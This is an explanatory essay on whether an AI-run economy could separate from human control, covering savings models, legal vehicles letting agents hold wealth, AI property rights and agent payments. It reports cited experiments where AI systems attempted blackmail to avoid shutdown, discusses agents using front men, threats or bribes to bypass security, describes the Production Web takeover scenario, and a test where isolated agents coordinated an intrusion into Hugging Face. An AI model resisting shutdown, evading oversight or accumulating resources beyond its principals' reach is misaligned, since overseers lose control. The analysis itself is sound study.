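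In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel interviews two economists about why demand is unlikely to collapse and what would happen if some people or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. Such owners would always want more capital, so they would never run out of things to buy.

Hoarding could stop the steel and robot loop. If the steel company sold its output for money and kept the cash, the robot builder would have no customer the following year. A machine economy can run without consumers, but only if somebody or something keeps spending its income. It also needs investment to go to the right places, as Tugan-Baranovsky saw, or it will pile up steel that no one has the capacity to use.

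### Whether it would run out of savers

New machines have to be paid for before they earn anything. Most people save out of wages, so if automation lowers wages, it could also shrink the savings that fund new machines. Kotlikoff makes this argument in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, where he summarises *Robots Are Us*, his paper with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs.

People in that model work when young and live off their savings when old. The young either write code or become priests, who stand for the work that only people can do. Then a technical advance makes code last longer. Demand for coders jumps, wages rise, the young save more, and the economy booms. But the old code keeps working, so firms eventually need fewer people to write new code, and coders must compete with code written by earlier generations. Their wages fall and they save less, while the old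 spend their capital before they die. If capital shrinks enough, output can end up lower than it would have been without the advance. Except in extreme cases, the economy settles at this poorer level and doesn't collapse entirely.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that people save only for their own old age and leave nothing to their children. Kotlikoff argues that this is more realistic than the usual assumption that families care about all their descendants. That may be true for most households, but much investment comes from company profits and from rich people who die with large estates, and neither source disappears when wages fall. Kotlikoff reports that journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural.

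Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself without any saving by workers. They add a third input to the usual capital and human labour: artificial labour, which does the work of people but which investors can own and expand like capital. "Breakaway" happens when

(saving from capital income) + (saving from artificial labour's income) ≥ required investment

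The required investment covers wear and tear and the cost of automating further tasks.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which capital earns $40 billion, artificial labour $15 billion and workers $45 billion. Owners save 40% of what capital and artificial labour earn, or $22 billion. Continued automation requires $25 billion of investment, so it still depends on workers' savings. More automation shifts income towards artificial labour but reduces output to $95 billion because the new systems are inefficient. Capital now earns $38 billion, while artificial labour and workers earn $28.5 billion each. Owners save $26.6 billion. If the investment needed is still $25 billion, owners can fund it without workers' savings, so the economy has reached breakaway even though it has become poorer.

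This possibility is one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, and it makes the missing-savers objection much less reassuring. Automation can fund itself without raising output if it moves enough income to those who reinvest. But breakaway can be temporary, because further automation may cost more than the extra saving it generates. Breakaway is also purely financial, so an economy could reach it while people still did a large part of the work.

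Other models give similar results. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes an economy that produces with capital alone. If the share of output saved never falls below a positive minimum, growth accelerates until the model's capital stock becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, and the result mainly reflects the model's omission of resource limits, such as a finite supply of ore.

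In one simulation in Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026), the economy grows by 11.7% a year if households choose how much to save, and by 2.2% if saving stays at 23%, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). The technology is the same in both cases. Saving rises mainly because automation gives capital a larger share of income, which is the opposite of what happens in *Robots Are Us*. In the benchmark calculation, households that live hand to mouth suffer a loss equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. If the model is right, an economy can grow fast while people with no savings suffer a severe loss.

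AI agents could make saving even more reliable. An agent that controlled capital for its own ends would not grow old and spend its savings, and it might have no use for consumption. The trading program whose owner has died is already such a saver. If these agents bought machines with their earnings instead of holding cash, and if new machines still earned back their cost, they would remove the obstacle described in *Robots Are Us*.

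But human savers could remove it too, as they do in Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, so a machine economy can grow without agents that save for themselves. Who does the saving still matters, because a robot factory that shareholders pay for stays tied to people through ownership, while one that an agent pays for out of earnings no one can claim lacks that tie from the start.

### What machines still can't do without people

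The technological claim is harder to defend in 2026. The steel and robot loop has only two products, but a real robot also contains chips, motors, bearings, batteries and wiring, each with its own suppliers. Machines would have to make all of these parts and the equipment used to produce them.

A few tasks that machines can't do can limit the output of a whole economy. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". Because of them, growth accelerates slowly even when machines improve rapidly and do most of the work. Suppose that building a robot takes 100 hours of work, one step after another, and people do 5 of those hours. Even if machines did the other 95 hours' work instantly, each robot would still take 5 hours. Production would be twenty times faster, but it would still stop without human workers.

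Chips would probably be the hardest thing for an economy to produce without people. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and chip factories need very pure chemicals from other specialised firms. An economy without people would have to make the chips, the lithography machines and the mirrors, and replace the engineers who keep the factories running.

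Machines use a lot of **power**, so a growing machine economy would need new power plants, cables and transformers. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, and skilled workers still do much of the winding by hand.

**Construction and repair** are difficult because the surroundings keep changing. A factory can present the same part to a robot in the same position all day, but a building site may have a wall today where the floor was open yesterday. A repair robot might have to find a leaking valve behind a row of pipes, work out why it failed, and free a rusted bolt without breaking it. The worked example leaves out this work because it accounts for wear only by replacing 5% of robots a year, although mines, furnaces and power lines wear out too.

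Humanoid robots could eventually do much of this work, because people designed most tools and workplaces for human bodies. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, named three remaining difficulties in early 2026: real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale. He said the hand was harder, electromechanically, "than everything else combined", according to PJ Media (2026). The outlet reported in May that the Chinese firm AgiBot seemed to have partly solved the hand problem, and that Optimus had not yet done so. This evidence is thin, because it comes from a political commentary site and a businessman with a financial interest in the robots. But that interest gives Musk a reason to play down the difficulties, which makes his admission that they remain in both using and making the robots more credible.

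None of these obstacles looks permanent. People already do all of this work, and no known law of nature prevents machines from learning to do it. Imas expects services to stay scarce when part of their value is that a person provides them, and these could keep many people employed. But the demand for these services comes from human customers, and a steel company run by software would have no reason to buy them.

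An almost closed machine economy could also buy what it couldn't make. Suppose the robots in the earlier example have unlimited ore, but each new robot needs a chip that only people can produce. If the chip makers charge 6 tonnes of steel per chip, a new robot costs 10 tonnes instead of 4, and the number of robots grows by 5% a year instead of 20%. Growth would stop if they charged 16 tonnes, which would give people 80% of all the steel. To charge close to that much, the chip makers would have to avoid undercutting one another, and they would lose all of this income once the robots could make the chip themselves.

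## Whether AI agents could own or control resources for themselves

A machine economy could run for decades while people owned every mine, factory and chip in it. It would separate from people completely only if AI systems came to control resources that no person could claim, which is the second premise of the argument for decoupling.

An AI agent could control money, or direct how it is spent, without any legal right to it. Suppose an agent sells translations and $100,000 builds up in an account. *Legal ownership* of the money can be separate from *control of the account*, the practical ability to spend it, just as an heir can own the money in a digital wallet but be unable to spend it without the password. *Direction* is harder to see, because a person might own the account, know the password and still approve every payment the agent proposes.

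### Who owns an agent's earnings now

By default, the $100,000 belongs to the agent's user. Bayern (2014) notes in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The agent's contracts are therefore its user's contracts, and customers owe their fees to the user. If the user dies, the heirs inherit the claim, and if there are no heirs, the state generally takes the property.

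An AI system can't own the money itself because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can have rights and duties of its own. People and companies are legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep AI from ever becoming one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). AI systems had no rights to lose, so for now these laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but it was not among the four laws in force by September.

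The bans leave a large gap because, as AI Frontiers points out, they don't address whether an AI system can run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Utah and Tennessee have laws that let software govern a company through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, according to the essay *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*. An Ohio bill, as introduced in 2025, would close part of the gap by barring AI systems from owning property and from leading a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

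### Companies with nobody in them

An agent would not need rights of its own if it could direct a company that was accountable to no one. In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that bought back all its own shares until it had no owners. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, found a seemingly easier method that uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US company whose owners are called members.

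A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The statute lists the rules that founders can't override, and Bayern noticed that this one isn't listed. A founder could therefore set up an LLC, write an operating agreement that keeps it going without members and leaves its decisions to a program, and then resign. The LLC could still own property, open a bank account and hire a lawyer.

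Critics replied that courts would find some way to stop this, because Bayern's reading strayed too far from legal experience, because judges would fear a robot takeover, or because the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019) rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* But the original argument rests on the wording of a statute, not a court ruling, and a legislature could defeat it by adding one line.

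In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) argued that an LLC with no members is much like one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. This argument would be harder to legislate away. But powerless members can still receive profits, which matters for decoupling. That difference would disappear if the program kept all the profits and the members couldn't force it to pay any out.

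Bayern also argued that one permissive jurisdiction would be enough. US courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed, so an LLC formed in a permissive state could probably operate in others.

Delaware could become such a jurisdiction, though on stricter terms than Bayern imagined. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage in a supervised trial. The bill is pending until the legislature returns in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's article *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026).

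Each AIC would have exactly one member, who would supply its capital and receive whatever was left when it closed. Either the agent or the member could decide to pay out profits. An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve, and its operating agreement couldn't override this rule, which would close the gap Bayern found. Applicants to the trial would also have to swear that they could terminate their agent.

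The draft still has weak points. By default the member can dissolve the AIC at any time, but the draft doesn't list this power among the rules that the operating agreement can't change, so a member could apparently give it up in the agreement. The member also need not be a person, and only companies and other organisations could apply to the trial. One AIC can't be the member of another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member of an AIC, and whether any person is behind that LLC depends on its own documents.

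*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) defends the plan as a way to keep agents within reach of the courts, and argues that a ban would push autonomous businesses offshore and onto anonymous networks. John Nay's company leads the trial's development with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Fasken reports that critics see no need for the AIC or for moving AI out of companies that people run. Delaware also has a financial motive. Company fees and taxes bring in about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary of State has indicated that income from AICs is part of the rationale. This motive makes Bayern's point about a single permissive jurisdiction more plausible, because states compete for this business.

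In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and its deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own as well as operate, with human shareholders optional, according to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026).

The bill goes less far than the announcement. The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), still defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to it and share its profits and losses. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes the draft's "automated company" as one that needs no employees or other human staff for ordinary operations. This would let AI do the company's work without making it an owner. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*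 reports that in August, while the bill was still in the Senate, the leader of the governing party's senators said they would amend it to require responsible humans.

### Wallets that need no legal identity

A bank has to identify its customers, but a cryptocurrency network only checks that whoever sends a payment has the right private key, a long secret number that matches a public address. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second and start receiving money.

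Bayern saw in 2014 that this would let software run a business without a company or a bank. One example is a program that stores backup copies of people's files, charges in bitcoin and pays for its own disk space. Suppose it takes in $1,500 a month and spends $1,100 on servers. If only the program has the key, it accumulates $400 a month that no person can spend. The same program could pay people to refill vending machines, buying their labor just as it buys disk space. Bayern thought somebody might create such a business for the technical challenge, or because its customers wanted a service with no profit margin.

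Whether the program really controls the money depends on who else can get the key. The owner of an ordinary server can usually copy the key from the machine's memory. Special hardware can hide the key even from the server's owner, but the owner can still shut the server down. Doing so could strand the money, and nobody would gain from it.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes an entire economy built this way, in which agents would be "economic peers to humans". It would run on blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain without a central operator. One agent would hire another by locking a payment into a smart contract, which would release the money after checking the second agent's cryptographic proof that it had done the job. Agents would spend their earnings on computing time, electricity, storage and other agents' services, and so maintain themselves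 without human financial help. Xu calls this "decoupling" from human infrastructure and argues that it is necessary because an agent that depends on a human intermediary remains a tool.

This is a proposed design, and its hardest problems lie outside the blockchain. A smart contract can verify a calculation but not whether a parcel arrived. Xu acknowledges this and says it needs new solutions. Somebody would also still own the chips and power plants, and could refuse to sell. Xu suggests agents without assets could borrow against their reputation, which they would lose if they defaulted. But an agent can create a new identity for almost nothing, so a lender could lose far more than the agent's reputation was worth.

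Xu also wants safeguards that would make agents less independent than the proposal first suggests. Contracts would limit what agents could buy, several parties would have to approve large payments, and designated bodies could halt a dangerous agent's transactions. Human sponsors would be liable at first, with insurance and agents' own deposits gradually taking over. Xu would tax agents' surplus to pay for basic services for everyone. These provisions would let people keep a say over the agent economy and a share of its income. Without them, the design would be close to a plan for separating that economy from human welfare.

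### Agents that have held money

Three well-known experiments show how far agents have come in practice.

| Project | Who set it up | Money | Who could shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantoid (from 2015) | Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar and artist | Cryptocurrency tips from viewers, used to commission more sculptures | Whoever had the sculpture could unplug it |
| Truth Terminal (2024) | Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand | $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, then donated tokens worth over $1 million on paper | Ayrey, who ran the bot and looked after its wallet |
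| Claudius (2025) | Anthropic and the AI company Andon Labs | A small shop's takings; its net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800 in about a month | Either company |

Plantoid comes closest to Bayern's self-funding business, though it is a metal flower with a simple program, not an AI agent. It earns enough to reproduce only if people enjoy it, so it is closely tied to what people want.

Truth Terminal was a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Almost all of its wealth came from gifts, including a joke cryptocurrency that someone else created and the bot promoted. Its case shows that an agent with no legal status can attract money, but it is poor evidence that agents can support themselves by selling something useful.

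Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude, ran a shop in Anthropic's office, where it set prices and chose stock while people filled the shelves. It sold some items below cost and gave too many discounts, and at that rate it would have run out of money in about five months. Claudius was an early 2025 model, so its loss is weak evidence of what agents could earn in late 2026.

In all three cases, people could shut the agent down. Agents that nobody controls may still exist, but they would be harder to find because nobody would have to report their balances.

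### Front men and managers who can't say no

An agent could also pay a person to own things on its behalf. Growiec and colleagues call such people human "puppets". The person might open an account, sign a lease or register a company, and then follow the agent's instructions. Banks would find a real customer with real documents. Criminals already use people called money mules in this way.

An agent that uses a front man risks losing its money, because he legally owns it and an agent with no legal standing can't sue him. Suppose he earns $1,000 a month for holding $60,000. Disappearing with it would gain him five years' pay. If the agent instead splits the money among twelve front men, each paid the same $1,000 a month, each can steal only five months' pay, and most might prefer to keep the job. An agent could also require a second key for every payment, or use threats. In *How to Count AIs*,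 Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

This route works only while it stays hidden, because police who discovered it could freeze the accounts and prosecute the front men. The agent could still do harm before then. Xu warns that an agent with money could hire people to do things that its own safety filters prevent it from doing, or bribe people to bypass security.

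Delegation is the most likely way for agents to gain control of resources, because it requires no secrecy. Suppose a retailer lets agents choose its suppliers. In the first year a manager checks every contract, and by the third she checks only one in a hundred. By the fifth she has left, and the agents hand most decisions to other agents. Arbel and colleagues observe that agents already make countless decisions that no human thinks of, reviews or approves, and that people delegate to avoid this work.

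The retailer's owners still have the legal right to overrule the agents, but to use it they would have to notice a problem and be able to afford to fix it. If the company makes $20 million a year and would need two years without profit to rebuild a human staff, switching off the agents would cost $40 million. The owners might tolerate a lot of waste before paying that much.

The shareholders would still receive dividends. Delegation therefore weakens people's say over a company before it affects their income, and it does not by itself increase the agent-controlled share. That share would start to grow if the agents reinvested all the profits and the shareholders could no longer force a payout.

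Xu writes that machines lack intrinsic motivation and that somebody else must specify their goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that the goals an AI system ends up pursuing are not identical to those its makers or users intended, and that money, energy and computing power would help with almost any goal. The two views are compatible, because an agent told to maximise a warehouse's throughput could go on buying warehouses long after its owner stopped wanting them, without any greed or self-awareness.

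### Whether AI systems should have property rights

Some scholars think the law should let AI systems own property openly rather than leave them to find workarounds. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for this on grounds of human safety in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from a conflict in which people can switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals they dislike, and a capable system can deceive or attack those people first.

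Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AI systems could then profit from repeated trade, so each would have something to lose by attacking the other. For example, if peace brings a side 3 units a year, and a surprise attack brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, the totals are equal after two years, and peace is ahead by 9 to 7 after three.

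In a companion paper on economic flourishing, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would also raise output. Workers who keep what they earn have an incentive to find valuable work and do it well, which is one reason free labour has tended to outperform slavery and serfdom. The analogy is weaker for AI systems, because slaveholders could not choose what the people they enslaved wanted, but developers can at least partly shape what a system pursues and so may not need to pay it.

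The argument about accountability is more immediate. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with goals and assets could respond to fines, or to a court order cutting off its access to computing power, whether or not it was conscious. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that prison means nothing to a machine, Milei replied that legal personhood would let the authorities fine AI entities, seize their assets or dissolve them.

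However, fines deter only those with something to lose. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. A company with $5 million can pay in full for $1 million of harm, but if its owner splits it into a hundred companies with $50,000 each, a victim of one of them can recover at most $50,000. Entities that run on the same model could also all fail at once, which would defeat attempts to pool the risk. Requiring each entity to hold capital would be much less effective as a result, and under current rules the model's developer would bear only a small part of the cost.

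The deeper objection is that property rights for AI agents would create the separation that people fear. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They doubt that these systems are conscious in a way that could justify human-like rights, and they warn of losing control over machine corporations. At present, a judge who found an agent's hidden wallet could order the money returned to a person, but if the agent owned the money, the judge would have to protect it from people who wanted it back.

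The safety argument also weakens as AI systems need people less. Suppose trade with people brings an AI system only 1.2 a year instead of 3, while an attack still brings 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that. The total gains from peace would then take twenty years to match those from an attack, instead of two. By then the system might have two decades of savings, and people would find it much harder to withdraw the rights. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest while each side has skills the other needs, and the rights would offer much less protection afterwards.

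Denying AI agents legal rights would not remove the danger that they accumulate wealth and power. AI Frontiers concedes that such rights could help a rogue AI do so, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might manage without them. It therefore prefers narrow restrictions, such as keeping AI systems out of the stock market, to a ban on every kind of legal status. The scale of an agent's holdings matters more than whether it has any. A small deposit that a court could seize would give an agent something to lose, while a right to own companies and reinvest their profits without limit would let its wealth compound until no one could claim it.

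## Why trade might move to agents, and how far it has

The wealth AI agents could come to control depends partly on their share of the economy's trade. Economists have reason to expect that share to grow, because agents can make trade cheaper and faster. But so far, the payments that researchers can trace to agents are tiny compared with ordinary online shopping, and the most widely quoted counts of these payments are badly inflated.

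### The cost of making a deal

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people at all, when they could hire a contractor for each task. He answered that using a market takes time and money. A buyer has to find sellers, compare prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A company avoids some of these transaction costs by giving the work to its own staff.

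Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. Suppose a baker values an hour at $40 and takes half an hour to get each quote for flour. Each quote costs $20, so the baker may stop after three. An agent that uses 20 cents' worth of computing per quote could collect a hundred for the same $20. Some deals that people don't bother with now would also become worthwhile. Because computing limits an agent more than time does, it could keep dozens of negotiations open for months.

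Some of these savings would cancel out. If every job applicant's agent sends hundreds of tailored applications, employers will receive more than they can sort. Sellers may respond to agents that compare prices well by making prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the net effect on people's welfare as an open question.

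Speed is another reason to leave trade to agents, and it tends to push people out of the process. Confirming a payment by hand takes 3 to 10 cents' worth of time for someone whose time is worth $25 an hour, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. If a company's agent made 10,000 one-cent purchases a day, the purchases would cost $100 and approving them would cost $300 to $1,000, so the company would probably set a budget and stop looking at individual payments.

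### Firms made up only of AI systems

Cheaper contracting should lead companies to do less themselves and buy more from others. But AI could also make large companies easier to run, which would have the opposite effect. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models how this might happen.

Every worker in the model, human or AI, has some skill at each task and some skill at coordinating with others. The supply of people is fixed, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it likes at a fixed cost per copy. Companies compete until none makes a profit. In the paper's worked example the tasks are coding and writing, and each worker in a firm of m workers produces

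L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is the team's competence at the tasks and c is its average coordination skill. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the friction of dealing with more colleagues, which gets worse with size as long as c is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks when the number of workers is

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

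The human coders and writers have a c of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of 6. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c reaches 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size. Competence depends heavily on the weaker of a team's two skills. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8 working alone, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. This is how a team of people can outperform an AI system that is better than the average person.

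The effect on jobs depends on whether AI improves at the tasks, at coordination, or at both. If AI only matches the average person at both, all fourteen people in the example stay employed, but the coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy. If AI becomes superhuman at the tasks but coordinates no better, the best size for an AI firm stays at about seven copies. If its coordination skill passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market, though firms that employ people can survive in a small one.

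Jobs can also disappear gradually or all at once. In a variant of the example, people refuse to work for less than an AI copy costs. As AI gets better at the tasks, the number of specialists in a firm that mixes people and AI falls gradually from about 4.6 to none. As AI gets better at coordinating, the specialists' employment doesn't change at first. Once its coordination skill reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms undercut human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

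Imas and colleagues stress that these are consequences of the model's assumptions, not forecasts. The model's main limitation for studying decoupling is that it takes customers' demand as given. Every firm sells to somebody who wants the product, so the model can produce firms with no workers but not an economy with no human customers. It also gives a reason to be wary of using payments to measure what agents do, since a giant AI firm could coordinate millions of copies internally without prices or payments.

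It is unclear whether AI systems coordinate well enough for this. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that coordination among agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. They also describe a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and mounted a 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a coordination failure, because the agents held false shared beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. The test is also evidence that hundreds of agents can act together without anyone organising them.

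### The Production Web

*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, includes an invented scenario, "The Production Web", in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies so well that they let it direct their staff. It soon replaces managers, engineers and some chief executives. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job. Output soars, goods get cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so almost all of them either automate fully or close.

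Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then form a web with a new generation of robotic manufacturers. Together they need nothing from companies outside the web, though they still sell cheap products to everyone else. The companies' goals are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Regulators try to audit them but find few records that a person can understand. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only placating them.

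By the time people are sure of the answer, they depend on the web for basic needs and can't stop it. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air. In the best ending, people manage to shut the web down and then live through decades of hardship.

Critch and Russell attribute the handover of control to two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. The second pressure matters most for agent trade. If one supplier's agent can agree terms in a second and another supplier's sales manager needs two days, buyers in a hurry will choose the agent, and people will drop out of the market without anyone intending to exclude them.

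The story is weakest where the companies turn from helpful to harmful. They stop benefiting people only because the companies no longer need people and because owners and governments have lost practical control. The story assumes both conditions, which are premises of the argument for decoupling. It shows how the steps could fit together, but not how likely they are.

Competition between states could make regulation more likely to fail. *TASRA* warns that if only some places adopt rules, harmful algorithms may simply operate elsewhere. A state that wanted fees and taxes would have a reason to admit automated companies that its neighbours had banned. Delaware's interest in income from AI-managed companies is an early sign of that incentive.

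### The cost of checking the work

A company that can't tell whether an agent did a job properly has a reason not to give it the job. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. This helps explain why the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

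A company also has less reason to check an agent's work when other people bear part of the loss from mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts a supply contract for $1 and a lawyer charges $300 to check it. One unchecked contract in 200 contains a mistake that costs $100,000, so skipping the check costs $500 on average. A company that bore the whole loss would hire the lawyer. If other people bore half the loss, skipping the check would cost the company only $250 on average, less than the lawyer's fee, so it would take the risk.

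High checking costs therefore slow the spread of agents only if companies are liable for the damage their agents cause. Otherwise companies have an incentive to use agents unchecked, and hidden errors build up across the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this would lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which agents use real resources to meet measurable targets but much of what they produce isn't what people want.

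They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can later spot mistakes. Experts who record what they know also provide the data used to train their replacements. Using one AI system to check another can give false confidence, because both may miss the same mistakes.

Catalini, Hui and Wu identify three forces that could prevent this outcome:

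- **Observability** means tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can review quickly.
- **Accelerated mastery** uses AI-driven practice to train people who no longer learn on the job, much as a flight simulator trains pilots.
- **Graceful degradation** means building systems that fall back on safe behaviour when human oversight lapses.

Their argument applies best to work that takes judgement to assess. A program can check a calculation without human time, and a wrong answer to a one-cent data request does little damage. If checking is the main obstacle, agents should start by buying small, standardised services, and most of the recorded payments fit that pattern.

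### Closed platforms or an open network

Agents can trade only on websites that allow them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The bowling-shoe agent has better access to the platform's data and needs no setup, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most and ignore better offers on other sites.

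Platforms also have reasons to keep outside agents away, including control over how customers see their brand. *OpenAI launches shopping assistant*, by the reporter Rachyl Jones (2025), described an internet dominated by closed platforms, where outside software needs permission to work with a shop's systems. By then, OpenAI had agreed deals with Walmart and Target for purchases inside ChatGPT. Its new shopping tool searched the whole web but sent users to the shop's own site to pay.

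In an open network, any agent could find and deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. Buyers could switch sellers easily, and no platform could take a large cut of every sale. But someone would still have to vouch for strangers and settle disputes, which platforms do now. Closed platforms would be easier to tax and regulate, because a government could deal with a few companies instead of millions of agents, but those companies would keep more of the gains.

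Open standards may not prevent concentration either. According to a report that the crypto firm Keyrock produced with Coinbase and others, Coinbase and Stripe each operate in five of the six layers of the emerging payment system for agents, from wallets to settlement.

### How agents pay

Google's payment mandates and the checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe adapt ordinary shopping to agents. Google donated its protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate. The card networks have their own versions, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes protocols that extend existing card fraud checks and authorisation to purchases an agent starts.

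Cards work for a $120 pair of shoes but not for a one-cent data request, because the card fee would exceed the price. The most widely used alternative is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used.

An x402 payment begins when an agent requests something from a website, such as a company's latest accounts. The site replies with code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, and a go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee. The site then supplies the accounts. No person takes part, although a person or company has normally funded the agent's wallet.

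By July 2026 x402 had backing well beyond the crypto industry. Its foundation launched that month with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo had released another standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March. Visa reports that it handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

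One stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 99.6% of the money that moves through x402, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigations company TRM Labs. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address, which gives people more control than the word "blockchain" might suggest. An agent that held its savings in USDC could spend them only as long as Circle didn't freeze them.

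### What the payment counts hide

The analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% were for less than 10 cents. Agents used the payments to buy computing power, up-to-date web data, help from more capable AI models and security checks on code.

A high number of x402 payments is weak evidence of trade, because an operator can fake millions of them by sending money between its own wallets. This costs the operator almost nothing, since facilitators cover the fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The fees for all of them came to about $356,000.

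Ling and colleagues traced the payments into and out of each wallet and sorted them into three groups. At least 21% were fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money moved in a completely closed loop. Another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Only 15% reached someone outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

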